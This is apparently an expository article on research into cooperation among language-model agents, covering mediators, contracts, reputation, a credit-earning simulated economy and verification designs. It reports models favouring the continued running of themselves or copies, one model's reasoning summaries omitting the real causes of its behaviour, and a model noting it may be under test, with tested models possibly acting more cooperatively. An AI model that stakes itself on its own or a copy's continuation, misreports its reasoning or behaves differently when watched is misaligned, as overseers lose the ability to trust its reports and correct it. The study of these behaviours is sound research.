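Tewolde and colleagues then compared ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's record, or agree on payments that depended on what each did. They could also delegate their decision to a mediator, a program that chooses based on who else has delegated. A mediator can cooperate for its users if everyone delegates, and defect if someone doesn't. The table shows average payoffs on the same scale. For the last column, the researchers applied replicator dynamics to the mix of models.

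| Rules | Average over the six models | After higher-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with each partner's record | 0.32 | – |
| New partners, with their past partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation did worst, even though theory shows it can support full cooperation. The extra information that stern judging and similar rules need made the models less cooperative. When partners changed every round, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those who had no record.

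The success of contracts in CoopEval is compatible with Huang and colleagues' theorem, because those contracts could cover every action and the theorem concerns actions or circumstances that contracts cannot cover.

### A model that gives without a return

Some newer models give to others with no prospect of a return. In October 2026, Perrault and Wilder put three models in a simulated economy where each had to earn credits to keep running (*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*). Each model chose between packages of work that set both its own pay and the pay of another model, which would not learn of the choice.

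Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly any other model as highly as credits for itself, which is the limit of Huang and colleagues' formula as λ grows. It accepted work it liked less so that the other model could have work that model preferred, and it let itself be shut down to keep the other model running. Its choices changed little when it was told that future partners would see them, so a wish for a good reputation does not explain its generosity.

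GPT Sol 5.6 weighted another model's credits as heavily as its own only if the prompt described that model as its continuation or copy, or as having similar goals. GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 both gave more when their choices were public, which suggests that their giving depended partly on the prospect of future returns.

The other model in this experiment had no opportunity to help or refuse, much like the recipient in a dictator game, so the results do not show that Claude Fable 5.1 would keep helping a known defector. Claude Fable 5.1 was more willing to let another model shut down if that model spent its spare credits on video games. Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can greatly alter how these models behave, so the results may not carry over to other settings.

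### Which models spread

A generous model will not stay in use for long if users switch to models that earn more for them. Huynh and colleagues simulated this process with payoffs from games between different models. In populations of 6 or 30, agents tended to copy others who earned more.

In the smaller population, all six agents played in the same group, and selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed 2 units a round and then skipped the last round. At a 90 per cent risk of disaster, populations shaped by selection reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random. In the population of 30, agents played in random groups of six, and selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50 and 90 per cent. That model almost always gave exactly its fair share when playing with copies of itself. At a risk of 10 per cent, selection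 favoured Qwen3-235B in both populations.

A simplified example shows why population size matters. Suppose the risk is 90 per cent, five players give 20 units each and the sixth gives 18. The pool is 2 units short, so the sixth player can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2. All six can expect to lose about nine tenths of what they could have had, but the sixth is slightly ahead of the rest. If that player is one of 30, it still expects 2.2 units, but the other 29 have no reason to copy it because they average 16.9, as most of them are in groups that reach the target.

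Selection did not favour Grok 4.20, the model that gave the most, in either population. In mixed groups, it earned less than every other model. Selection could thus support a model that contributes its share, but not one that keeps contributing after the pool is full. The winner could change, however, when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the candidate models.

Larger groups have a different effect from larger populations. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies as computer code, some with selfish instructions and some with collective ones. They simulated 512 users who copied higher earners. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and welfare was low. In their public goods game, contributors get back half of what they give in a group of 4 but only about 3 per cent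 in a group of 64, so a contributor's loss grows with group size.

### Unconditional help, conditional help and verification

A designer who wants cooperative agents has at least three options. The agent can always help, play tit for tat, or check whether its partner is prosocial and help only if it is. The table shows payoffs over ten rounds of the donation game, with the agent's payoff first and the partner's second. It assumes that checks are never wrong and do not reduce the agent's payoff.

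| Design | With a partner of the same design | With a selfish partner that always refuses | With a prosocial partner that is unable to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 20, 20 | −10, 30 | −10, 30 |
| Tit for tat | 20, 20 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| Help after verification | 20, 20 | 0, 0 | −10, 30 |

Verification is the only one of these designs that treats unwilling and unable partners differently, because it is based on what a partner is trying to do rather than what it has done. However, it also excludes selfish partners who would have reciprocated. An agent that refuses to help a tit for tat player for being selfish gives up most of the 20 units each could have earned. A combined design avoids this by always helping verified partners and playing tit for tat with everyone else, losing only 1 unit to each persistent defector.

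Checks do not have to be perfect. Suppose one partner in ten is prosocial and the rest always refuse to help. Over ten rounds, an agent that helps everyone loses an average of 7 units per partner. An agent that checks first makes a net gain if it recognises all the prosocial partners and mistakes fewer than 22 per cent of the selfish ones for prosocial.

Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code or instructions before they cooperate. This would be easier for simple programs than for language models, whose stated reasons are an unreliable guide to what they do. In Huynh and colleagues' study, several models correctly identified which strategy earned more at each level of risk but contributed the same amount whatever the risk. Perrault and Wilder found that GPT Sol 5.6's summaries of its reasoning left out much of the reason for changes in its behaviour. Behavioural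 tests can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test might act more cooperatively than usual. In GLM 5.3's case, 19 per cent of sampled responses mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation, even when nobody had told it so. Willis and colleagues' method avoids some of these difficulties because developers can read and test a strategy written as code before anyone uses it.

Conditional help requires less knowledge of the partner, and it can withstand deliberate attack. Ng and Shen simulated a market in which 18 selfish agents, all running the model DeepSeek-V3, produced and traded goods while hostile agents tried to cheat them. A mediator worked best of the eight arrangements they compared. The most effective of six hostile prompts reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3 per cent, but the market did not collapse.

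Mediators and contracts still leave agents free to do careless work where nobody can check it. Built-in concern for others can add the most there, and it does not require helping known defectors. A designer could give an agent a high λ towards partners who keep their agreements and a λ of zero towards those who break them. The agent would then work carefully even where no contract could enforce it, and would stop helping a partner who had clearly exploited it.
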